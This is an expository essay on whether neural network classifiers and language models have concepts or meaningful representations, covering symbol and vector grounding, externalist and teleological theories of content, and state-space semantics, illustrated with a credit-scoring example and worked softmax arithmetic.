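# Can machines share our concepts? Grounding, vector representations and explaining a classification to a person

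## Concepts, classifiers and three questions about a machine's verdict

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn one list of numbers into another. Engineers use such networks to build classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" for a photograph or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the numbers inside a network stand for anything, whether they stand for what a person would mean by the label, and whether anyone can explain the classification to the person it concerns.

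In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) introduce the problem through an invented mortgage applicant named Lucie. She fills in a form on her bank's website and gives the bank access to her social media accounts. A few minutes later the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. No human took a direct part in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit, which always outputs a number between 1 and 1000, computed the score, and another part of the system refused the application based on it.

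Lucie first asks what the 550 means. The bank answers that it is a credit score, which represents how creditworthy she is. That doesn't satisfy her, so her second question is what makes this number on a screen an assessment of her creditworthiness, and not of something else, or of nothing. Her third question is which meaningful considerations led to the 550. It might have been her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

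The bank offers Lucie a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections between them, each with its own weight. Nothing in the diagram mentions credit, so she cannot learn from it what 550 means. It doesn't help with her second question either, because the same starting program, trained on other data, could have ended up rating people's political affiliation or guessing their favourite films, and its diagram would also have consisted of layers and weights. For her third question, the bank lets her watch the network process her own case. The input is a list of about 100,000 integers, and the staff can explain some of them, such as the number of her Twitter followers and the number of commercial posts she has liked. They cannot explain the numbers after the input. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose first output is 13,483, and asks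 what that number has to do with her credit. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, and that only the network as a whole yields an assessment.

One might think that the words on the screen settle the matter, since a programmer chose them. Cappelen and Dever try this idea on SkinVision, a real program that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is malignant. Suppose that a programmer in a perverse mood had changed the interface, so that the calculation which now produces "Malignancy chance = 73%" printed a verdict of second-degree murder. SkinVision would not thereby have become legal software. It would be a mole detector with a silly label. So Lucie could have every weight in the network, and the printed label too, and still lack an answer to her second question. (Cappelen and Dever look for it outside the network, in its history and surroundings.)

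### What having a concept involves

The bank talks about creditworthiness and assumes that SmartCredit tracks the same thing. Whether it does depends on what it takes to have a concept. A concept is, roughly, what a thinker uses to sort things into a kind, draw inferences about them and form thoughts about them. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main options: a representation in the mind, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. People in all three camps still expect much the same from somebody who has the concept cat, and those expectations can be tested.

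Such a person can sort cats from other things, at least most of the time, but sorting is not enough for having a concept. The philosopher Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, points out that English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", and that a listener can do this without having any representation of either sound that could figure in deliberate thought. The listener may therefore tell the sounds apart without having a concept of either.

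A concept, unlike the category in the "r" and "l" case, is still used after the sorting is over. Someone who recognises an animal as a cat expects it to climb and hunt mice, even if they can't see it doing either. When they learn a new fact about cats, they can apply it to the next cat they meet. They can also combine the concept with others they have, and so think of a cat in a hat without having seen one.

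People can also find out that they were wrong. They may mistake a rolled-up jumper on a dark sofa for a cat, then see the error when they come closer. In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, Allen (1999) made this a test for creatures that cannot talk, which pass if they catch some of their own sorting errors and learn from them. Allen argues that an animal can only do this if it has some internal standard to compare with its first impression. Classifiers have difficulty with this test. A network improves through its errors during training, but a separate program finds those errors by comparing each output with the right answer. After training, an ordinary classifier has no such check, so it won't correct itself if it labels the jumper "cat".

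Sorting things well may not be enough to have a concept of them. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks the answer up in a table of recorded falls. The other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a certain test the table is right 83% of the time and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding consists in performance, the table understands falling objects better. But if performance is only evidence of understanding, one can prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. The second seems to fit concepts better, since a sorting score doesn't measure inference or the correction of mistakes, and a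 classifier could spot cats better than most people while still being more like the table in this respect.

Cat is also an unusually easy concept to test for. It is a natural kind, meaning roughly a grouping that exists in the world regardless of what people want from it. People assume from an early age that the members of such a kind share a hidden property that gives them their looks. Shea reports that children reliably count an animal born a skunk as a skunk, even after it comes to look and behave like a cat. A classifier that relied on looks alone might agree with those children about every ordinary photograph but disagree about this animal.

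A diagnosis depends partly on human practice. Shea's example is somebody who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles. This person is mistaken, because their word refers to the same disease as the doctor's, an inflammation of the joints. The inflamed joint would exist even if nobody had ever studied medicine. But doctors grouped certain conditions under that name, so a machine that found a different and equally real pattern in the same patients would not be diagnosing arthritis.

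Creditworthiness exists only because people lend money, and who counts as a good risk changes with the size and terms of the loan. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies lending technology, describes the basic job of an underwriting model as determining whether an applicant is likely to repay. SmartCredit's builders instead trained it on the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants. If those assessors had marked people down for living in certain neighbourhoods, a network that copied them perfectly would do the same, and one could argue about whether its output measured creditworthiness or only the assessors' idea of it. Lucie's case won't help settle the question, because she never got the loan and so nobody will learn whether she would have repaid it.

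### How a classifier reaches a label

A network starts out with useless weights. Its builders collect examples labelled with the right answers, run an example through the network, and compute an error score from the difference between the output and the right answer. They then use gradient descent, which works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. They repeat this over many examples. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that when training goes well, the network comes close to the best possible predictor of the label, given the input. This does not establish what the network relies on to predict the label.

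Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Successive layers of neurons turn a photograph into a vector representation, a list of numbers that we can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the last step.

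Suppose a photograph reaches the network's last step as the vector (2, 1, 0), and the network has three labels, each with its own weights: (1, 0.5, 0) for cat, (0.5, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 1) for toaster. The network scores each label by multiplying the vector by the label's weights, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Cat gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 2.5, dog gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and toaster gets 0. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives about 12.18, 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 20.57. The probabilities are about 0.59 for cat, 0.36 for dog and 0.05 for toaster, so the system prints "cat".

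These probabilities always add up to 1, so the network will divide that total among cat, dog and toaster even when the picture shows a bridge. Renaming the three labels A, B and C would not change any of the numbers, because the calculation doesn't use the names.

The same example shows what a step of training does. Suppose the animal was in fact a dog. A common error score is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, here −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. With this error score, gradient descent adds a small multiple of the vector to a label's weights if the label's probability was below its target (1 for dog, 0 for the other two) and subtracts one if it was above, in proportion to the gap. With a step size of 0.1, the weights for dog move from (0.5, 1, 0) to about (0.63, 1.06, 0) and those for cat from (1, 0.5, 0) to about (0.88, 0.44, 0). The same photograph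 now scores 2.32 for dog and 2.20 for cat, so the network labels it a dog. A real network would also adjust the weights in its earlier layers, which would change the vector.

It is tempting to look at the original numbers and decide that the first coordinate measures something like cattishness, since that is where the weight for cat is largest. A bit of geometry shows why one shouldn't. Rotate the whole space by about 53 degrees around its third axis, which replaces the first two coordinates (x, y) of every vector with (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y). Do this to the photograph's vector and to all the weights. The photograph moves from (2, 1, 0) to (0.4, 2.2, 0), and the rest follows:

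| Label | Original weights | Score | Rotated weights | Score | Probability, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | (0.2, 1.1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | (−0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.36 |
| Toaster | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.05 |

Every score is the same as before, because a score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and applying the same rotation to both changes none of these. But the first coordinate of the photograph has dropped from 2 to 0.4, and the weight for cat is now much larger on the second coordinate than on the first. So a single coordinate at this step does not necessarily mean anything.

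The argument applies only to steps of this kind. Where a network replaces negative numbers with zero, it does so coordinate by coordinate, so a rotation just before that point would change the outcome. Single neurons could therefore matter more in the earlier layers, though Freiesleben reviewed the evidence that single units represent human concepts and found it very weak. So the bank may well have been partly right in what it told Lucie, since 13,483 may mean nothing by itself. But a direction in the space, or a pattern across many neurons, could still stand for late payments, so it doesn't follow that only the network as a whole means anything.

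Language models learn by predicting words in large amounts of text. They get a vector for each word from the contexts in which it occurs, so "cat" and "dog", which occur in similar sentences, have similar vectors. This method is based on what Shea calls the distributional hypothesis, the idea that one can tell a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it.

### Three questions to keep apart

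One question is whether an internal state of the network represents anything. To represent something, a state must have content, which means it is about something and can be correct or mistaken. The internal value of 13,483 might go up whenever an applicant has a history of late payments. That would make it a useful sign of late payments, as smoke is a sign of fire, but being a sign isn't enough for content, since smoke can't be mistaken about fire. Lucie's second question, about what makes the 550 an assessment of her credit, is the same question about the network's output.

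If the state does represent something, does it represent a human concept? Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This standard is generous, and the concepts that meet it change over time, since nobody had the concept smartphone a hundred years ago. Freiesleben also describes a common argument among machine-learning researchers, that because people rely on certain concepts to do a task and networks now do the same task, networks must have developed the same concepts. The example of the falling objects gives a reason to doubt this, because a table and a formula can produce the same answers. SmartCredit might track a mixture of spending and reading habits that predicts an assessor's score very well but that no assessor has thought of.

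Can we convey to a person what the state represents? Lucie would like this because she wants to know what to change before she applies again, and that the bank did not treat her capriciously. A yes to the second question doesn't guarantee a yes here, because the network might use the concept of a late payment, just as she does, inside a calculation with too many steps for anyone to follow. Conversely, perhaps a person could learn a concept that started out in a machine, given enough examples. An explanation can also seem to succeed when it is false. The bank could tell Lucie that her income was too low, and she would understand at once, but her income might have had nothing to do with the 550.

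## Arguments that meaning needs a link to the world

Many philosophers think a representation gets at least part of its meaning from a link to the thing it represents. On this view, Lucie could study every weight in SmartCredit without learning what its numbers are about. These philosophers disagree about what kind of link is needed and whether a machine can have one.

### The dictionary, the room and the octopus

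The cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) posed the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, when many AI programs still worked by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by more characters, which the learner must look up in turn. The learner could keep doing this forever without finding out that one of the strings refers to cats.

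Harnad thought a rule-following program was in the same position. People could read its symbols and find them meaningful, but the meaning would come from the people. He asked how a symbol can refer to something in the world without depending on an interpreter for its meaning. His solution is to connect some symbols to the senses. A person who can recognise apples and pick them up has a direct connection between "apple" and apples. Not every word needs such a connection. In a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad recalls a study in which he and his colleagues found that a reader with direct connections for about 1,000 words could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions.

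People often confuse this problem with the Chinese room, which the philosopher Searle (1980) described in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagines himself in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside take the answers for a native speaker's, but Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

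Searle starts with a system that already gives the right answers and denies that it understands them, whereas Harnad asks how the symbols could come to mean anything. They also disagree about whether putting the program into a robot with a camera could help. Searle argues that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that he would apply the rules to them without knowing where they came from. Harnad thinks the right sort of sensory connection would solve his problem, because it wouldn't consist of symbols. If Searle is right, a machine that sorts photographs understands no more than one that answers questions in Chinese, but it is less clear that Harnad's problem applies to the machine that sorts photographs.

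The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself. Bender and Koller thought it would eventually give itself away, for instance when one of the islanders asked how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible replies to such questions, so in their version the octopus succeeds. Most readers will still feel that the octopus's use of "coconut" has nothing to do with coconuts.

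However, that feeling isn't much of an argument. The octopus learned from people who could see the coconuts, and it would have picked up different patterns if coconuts had been rarer or had grown underground. We need an account of what reference requires to tell whether such an indirect connection is enough.

### Twin Earth and the patient with arthritis

Putnam (1975) argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that what is inside a thinker, such as a mental image or a definition, doesn't determine what their words refer to. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical structure, abbreviated to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and fills the lakes and taps. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows about the difference. An Earthling called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth, with the same sensations and the same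 words running through his head. (The two can't be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but the same story could be told about a substance that bodies don't contain.) When Oscar says "water", he is talking about H₂O, while his double is talking about XYZ. Two people can therefore be alike on the inside and still refer to different things.

A critic can deny the claim about 1750 and suggest that "water" then applied to any clear, drinkable liquid on either planet, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam's defence relies on how people treat discoveries. If a jeweller tells you that the nugget you called gold is iron pyrites, you conclude that it was never gold. People seem to use "gold" for whatever shares a hidden nature with the usual samples, even when they don't know what that nature is.

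This works well for gold and cats. What counts as arthritis depends more on human practice, and an argument by the philosopher Burge in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) fits it better. Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it is painful, that old people often get it, and that he has it in his wrists and ankles. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this can't happen, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

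Burge then keeps the man's body and private history the same and changes only how the people around him speak. In this other community, doctors also apply "arthritis" to certain ailments outside the joints. The man says the same words to his doctor, and this time what he says is true. But nobody in this community has our concept of arthritis, so he can't be thinking about arthritis. The two cases differ only in how the community uses the word, so that usage, especially among doctors, helps determine what the man thinks.

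Some philosophers reply that the man has a private concept that covers thighs, and that he was only wrong about the word. This doesn't fit how he takes the correction, because he gives up his belief about his thigh and doesn't protest that he meant something else. Burge accepts that some mistakes are too large for us to credit the speaker with the usual concept. If someone who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink says they had an orangutan for breakfast, we wouldn't say they believe they had an ape.

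Suppose that two hospitals, one in each of Burge's communities, each train a network to find arthritis in scans, and that all the training scans happen to show hands and knees. The doctors agree about every scan, so the two networks can end up with identical weights. Both networks then label a scan of a thigh "arthritis". On Burge's view, the output could be a mistake in one hospital and correct in the other, and nobody could tell which by examining the weights. Burge's patient defers to his doctor and will change his mind if she corrects him, but the network's dependence on doctors ended with its training. If its output still gets its meaning from them, something other than deference must explain why.

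### Why a cat detector can be wrong about a fox

The externalist arguments show that surroundings matter, but not which part of the surroundings a given state is about. On a simple causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably activates it. Suppose a state in an image classifier is activated by cats, and also by foxes at dusk. We would like to say that the state means cat and is wrong about the foxes. The causal theory seems to rule this out, because the foxes activate the state too.

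A made-up example shows how the difficulty gets worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show cats and 20 show foxes at dusk, and that the state becomes active for 95 of the cats, 18 of the foxes and nothing else. If the state means cat, it has made 23 errors, by missing 5 cats and raising 18 false alarms. If it means cat-or-fox-at-dusk, it has made only 7, by missing 5 cats and 2 foxes. So if a state's meaning is the content that best fits its behaviour, this one would mean cat-or-fox-at-dusk rather than cat. Excluding the 7 photographs it missed would improve the fit further, until the state meant "whatever sets this state off" and could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content has an "or" in it.

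In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor (1987) tried to explain within a causal theory how a state that foxes sometimes set off can still mean "cat". He suggested that foxes set off the state only because cats do. If the connection with cats were broken, the connection with foxes would go too, but the connection with foxes could be broken without affecting the one with cats. This is plausible for a person who mistakes a fox for a cat. It's harder to apply to a network that reacts to pointed ears, because both connections depend on the ears and neither seems to depend on the other.

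Teleological theories base meaning on history instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that can't pump is defective. An internal state can have a function in the same sense. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. According to *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026), frogs whose detectors went off at shadows or airgun pellets went hungry, while those whose detectors tracked flies survived and reproduced. The detector's state therefore has the function of indicating flies, and when a pellet sets it off today, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

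But history can be ambiguous too. Nearly every small dark moving thing where the frogs lived was a fly, and nearly every fly was food, so selection would have favoured the same detector whether we say it was for flies, food or small dark moving things. Millikan and Neander, two leading defenders of teleological theories, disagree about this case. Millikan thinks the frog represents food, while Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, in which case the frog makes no error about the pellet.

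Teleological theories are easier to apply to classifiers because we can look up the training history. If the training photographs included foxes at dusk labelled "not cat", then each time the state responded to one, training made it slightly less likely to do so again. The state survived because it responded to cats, despite also responding to foxes, so it can mean cat under a teleological theory. If the training data contained no foxes, nothing in training favoured cat over cat-or-fox. The labellers would never have called a fox a cat, which seems relevant, but appealing to their concept as well as to the effects of training needs a further argument.

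### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a teleological theory to language models. The version of Harnad's problem that arises for neural networks they call the vector grounding problem. A language model's vectors aren't arbitrary, as Harnad's symbols were, since words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Still, its distance from other vectors doesn't seem to connect a vector with dogs any more than a dictionary definition would. (Some philosophers do think that relations among representations can supply meaning.)

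Part of the confusion, they think, is that people use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | How a system gets this connection |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory and motor representations, such as an image of a dog | What makes the image about dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | What those words refer to |
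| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog", so that both mean the same by it | How either speaker's representations got their meaning |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database | What makes the information about dogs |

Only referential grounding links words to things in the world. Logical words such as "and" may be an exception, since their meaning perhaps consists in the inferences they allow. Coelho Mollo and Millière classify Harnad's proposal as sensorimotor and object that it grounds one representation in another. This is a little unfair to Harnad, who requires a capacity to recognise and handle actual apples, not just an image of an apple.

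The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Meeting both conditions wouldn't show that a model understands anything, since cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them.

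Information about the world can be acquired indirectly. Most people have never seen enriched uranium and know about it only from what others have said or written, but they can still refer to it. Language models learn from text written by people who live in the world, so their states can also carry information about the world indirectly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, can meet the selection condition. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each of a set of prompts, and people rank the answers by standards that usually include factual accuracy. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model until its answers are predicted to rank well. Suppose that one of the language model's internal states carries information about which countries share a border.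 If the state helps to produce accurate answers, training will tend to preserve it because of the information it carries. Tracking borders is then its function, and it misrepresents them if it leads the model to put Portugal next to Italy. The state can represent borders even if it is often wrong, just as a prey animal that takes fright at almost everything can still represent predators.

This argument has the same sort of gap as the one about the fox. The people who rank the answers can only reward what they believe to be true. Where they share a false belief, training favours the answer that repeats it, so the training history seems to fit the function of matching the raters' beliefs at least as well as that of tracking the facts. A defender can reply that every detector detects its object by way of something nearer. A frog detects flies only through patterns of light on its retina, and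 we don't usually conclude that it represents patterns of light. That's a fair reply, but the defender still has to explain why the frog represents the fly rather than the light, and then show that the same reason favours tracking the facts over matching the raters' beliefs.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that text prediction alone may be enough for grounding in some restricted areas, such as the moves of a board game. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text with less stored information if it tracks what the text is about than if it memorises sentences.

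If either argument works, a model doesn't need a camera to refer to things. A camera wouldn't be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network's representations of sights, sounds and movements would be richly connected to one another. But its training would have rewarded it only for predicting recordings, just as a language model's training rewards it for predicting text.

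Coelho Mollo and Millière say much the same about bodies. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into small steps, and a robot carries them out. If the robot drops the apple, the language model's weights don't change, so they think the robot's body contributes nothing to what the model's states mean. In a 2026 blog post, they contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, so the body does contribute to what those states mean.

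Their treatment of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, is less convincing. They consider it a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training had no standard of success that depends on the world. But the caption "a cat on a sofa" is right for a photograph only if there was a cat on the sofa, which seems as good a standard as a rater's opinion about borders. An ordinary image classifier learns from labels in much the same way, so it is hard to see how it could qualify if CLIP doesn't.

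### Three objections

Harnad's 2023 post is partly a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, although he had only skimmed their paper beyond the abstract. He agrees that words can get their meaning from other words, as when a blind person learns about colour from people who can see. But the blind person already has many words connected directly to things they can touch or hear. A language model has none, so Harnad thinks its output means something to us but nothing to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. They say this difference concerns how the model's states got their meaning, while they are asking whether the states have any. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system needs some direct connections of its own before it can use anyone else's. The dictionary example makes this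 need seem obvious, but its reader is never corrected by somebody who knows what the words refer to, whereas a fine-tuned model in effect is.

Cojocariu objects to the selection condition. The world tested the frog's detector, and the frog itself ate or starved depending on how well the detector worked. A language model's states are instead tested for linguistic adequacy. People with their own connection to the world judge the model's sentences, and the model receives only a score for each one. On this account, the model is connected to the world only through its raters.

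He gives the example of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 of Earth's, dust storms replace rain, and anyone who steps outside unprotected will die. The settlers' use of "heavy", "storm" and "outside" changes as their lives change. The model's output will still include suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

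A teleological theory has an answer to this example. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets would keep snapping at them, and the theory counts this as an error because the frog's state gets its content from history and still means fly. The model's advice is likewise a serious mistake about Mars, one that a person who had slept through the journey might also make. If anything, such mistakes are evidence of content. Cojocariu's point about borrowing is harder to answer, since nothing happens to a chatbot when it is wrong. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions don't require the system itself to have anything at stake, and a critic who adds this requirement should explain why meaning depends on it. Cojocariu also complains that the model's states don't respond to present things as the frog's respond to a fly, but this has little force against an image classifier, whose output changes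 when the cat is taken away from the camera.

Wolfgang Stegemann makes a more sweeping objection in a reader's comment under the 2026 post. He argues that no causal relation, however complicated, amounts to meaning. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks a longer causal chain or a history of training changes nothing in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that they agree about understanding and never claimed it for language models. They can also reply that correlation is only one of their conditions, and that they added selection to allow for error.

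This probably won't satisfy Stegemann. A second reader, Wojciech Kryszak, notes that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, and asks what the difference is. Perhaps there isn't one, and content of this basic sort is common and unimpressive. Anyone who finds that absurd must also answer another of Kryszak's questions, which is how the electrical and chemical states of a brain come to mean anything. If causes and history can't explain meaning in machines, they can't explain it in neurons either, and the objector needs another explanation.

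### Reference inherited from people

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to give a machine's internal states a meaning of their own. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with the words and think a model may inherit their reference from the people who used them before. They draw on the externalist tradition that includes Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). On Kripke's account, somebody gives a baby a name, others pick it up, and each intends to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone far along the chain can refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. Many people know the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Dedekind in fact found first. These people have a false belief about Peano rather than a true belief about Dedekind.

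A language model that prints "Peano" learned the name from texts whose writers belonged to such a chain. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast this with ants that trace a sentence about Peano in the sand by coincidence. Unlike the ants' pattern, the model's output would have contained a different name if the writers had used one. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts, because the octopus got the word from people who were talking about them.

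Every link in Kripke's chain includes an intention, which language models may lack. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes an argument of this kind. An expression such as "bank" can stand for different things on different occasions, and only the speaker's intention settles which. If language models have no intentions, nothing settles what their words mean. A supporter of inherited reference might answer that a modest intention to use a word as others do is enough, and that a model that reliably continues the common usage has something close to it. The main dispute is whether a reliable habit can stand in for an intention.

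Cappelen and Dever prefer an account of meaning that doesn't depend on machine intentions. They think externalism is the right approach to AI systems, but that existing versions are too human-centred because they build in features of human speakers that a machine may lack. They propose identifying the role each such feature plays in the theory and letting something else fill it. For example, people anchor the word "gold" to a substance through their dealings with samples of it. SmartCredit has no such dealings, but its training on the assessors' scores can serve as the anchor. On this account, the 550 is about Lucie's credit risk because of how SmartCredit was trained, which answers her question about what makes the score mean that.

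If a theory can be loosened in this way, we need a test for when it has become too loose. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we prefer the theory of content that would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. A bank can learn a good deal from the 550 if it reads the number as a statement about credit risk, and very little if it reads it as one about film tastes. This standard is sensible, but it relies on interpreters, and Harnad wanted a meaning that didn't depend on them. Cappelen and Dever could reply that interpreters only help us choose the theory, which then explains meaning by the system's history.

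The history may not give a single answer, though. If the assessors usually judged creditworthiness well, we can treat their prejudices about certain neighbourhoods as errors in the samples, like a few pieces of iron pyrites in a collection of gold. If the prejudices affected most of the scores, it's less clear that the scores were samples of creditworthiness. The bank also uses the 550 to predict repayment, while the training only rewarded agreement with assessors, so a theory based on present use could give a different answer from one based on training.

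Near the end of their book, Cappelen and Dever ask what makes something a stop sign detector, and discuss adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that cause a network to misclassify it. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a network label it as a speed limit sign. If the network detects whatever triggers its "stop sign" label, then it detects stop signs without the stickers, along with some other odd patterns, and it made no mistake about the stickered sign. To count this as a mistake, we need a standard from outside the network's present behaviour. An externalist can find one in the history that connects the network with stop signs, so a network with the same weights but a different history might not be a stop sign detector.

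Content of this sort helps explain why engineers put one of the networks in a car and why they would call the crash a failure. One might object that it doesn't explain what the networks do, since both would send a car through the same junctions. It can't explain why the stickers changed the output, because the two networks would respond to them in the same way. To explain that, we have to look at what the network computes from the image.

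A system also needs very little to inherit reference. Burge's patient wrongly thought he had arthritis in his thigh, but we credit him with the concept because he knew a lot about arthritis and could reason with what he knew. The person who calls a fruit drink an orangutan also got the word from other people, but has no concept of orangutans. SmartCredit's output could be about creditworthiness even if the network were closer to this person than to the patient.

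## Arguments that meaning lies in relations and use

Someone who thinks an orangutan is a fruit drink has a word that refers to apes, but doesn't connect it with fur, trees or zoos. Some philosophers think that having a concept consists largely in making such connections. On this view, a person has the concept cat if one of their representations is related in the right way to those they have of animals, fur and mice. Its link to actual cats matters less. This idea seems to suit neural networks, because every vector representation has a position relative to others.

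### Positions in a space

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that representations in a network get their meaning from their positions in its space, so representations that are close together have similar meanings. He later illustrated this with a space in which each point is a face and each dimension is a property that people notice, such as the width of the nose. He drew three dimensions but guessed that people use at least twenty. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that the proposal explains some familiar findings, such as that people tend to agree about which things are similar and that they identify a word faster if they have just seen a related one.

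Fodor, who defended a causal theory of meaning, and the philosopher Ernie Lepore attacked the proposal in their book *Holism* (1992). They asked when two people have the same space. Your concept and mine can share a position only if our dimensions match, so the dimension for nose width in your space must also stand for nose width in mine. But to decide whether the dimensions match, we must already know whether they have the same meaning, and the positions were supposed to tell us when two things have the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore also thought the proposal made the meaning of each thought depend on all the others. What I mean by "dog" would then depend on what I mean by "lightbulb", and two people who differed about anything could hardly communicate.

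Laakso and Cottrell answer that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Rotating a network's space changes the coordinates of its points but not the distances between them. So we can give two networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair in each network, and correlate the two sets of distances. The correlation is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Distances of 1, 2 and 2 in one network and 10, 20 and 20 in another give a correlation of 1, because only the scale differs. The method also works for networks with different numbers of neurons.

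They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they presented each sample in four ways: as 12 readings of reflected light, as the same readings in binary digits, as patterns of activity in groups of input units, and as the sample's number in the list. They trained five networks on each version, all with three neurons between input and output. Each network yields 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples.

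Networks that received the same version of the input had correlations above 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 between networks trained on different versions of the light readings, and somewhat lower when one network had received only list numbers. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of neurons in the middle layer from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. When the rest learned from the light readings, they had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another but only 0.232 with the readings themselves, so they had not just copied the pattern in their input.

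This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could compare such networks, but the high correlations are less surprising than they look. The different versions of the light readings already correlated at between about 0.6 and nearly 1 before any training. The list numbers were really different from the readings, but the list was grouped by colour, so a sample's number carried some information about its label. Even so, the correlation between networks trained on numbers and networks trained on readings fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

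All the networks also learned the same five labels. Two networks that clustered the samples of each colour, and spaced the clusters about evenly, would have a very high correlation. This would only confirm that both could sort the colours. Neuroscientists who compare brains with models also have trouble matching the units of one with those of the other, and *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) offered them a method based on similarity. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about how a system works.

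### Rocks, Nebraska and the meaning of a dimension

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's research "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore's challenge. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore reply that it answers a different question. Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare networks with different numbers of neurons, while Fodor and Lepore wanted to know how people with different beliefs can have the same concepts, or even similar ones. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas a dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as the width of a nose. Churchland had not shown that similarity in one kind of space goes with similarity in the other.

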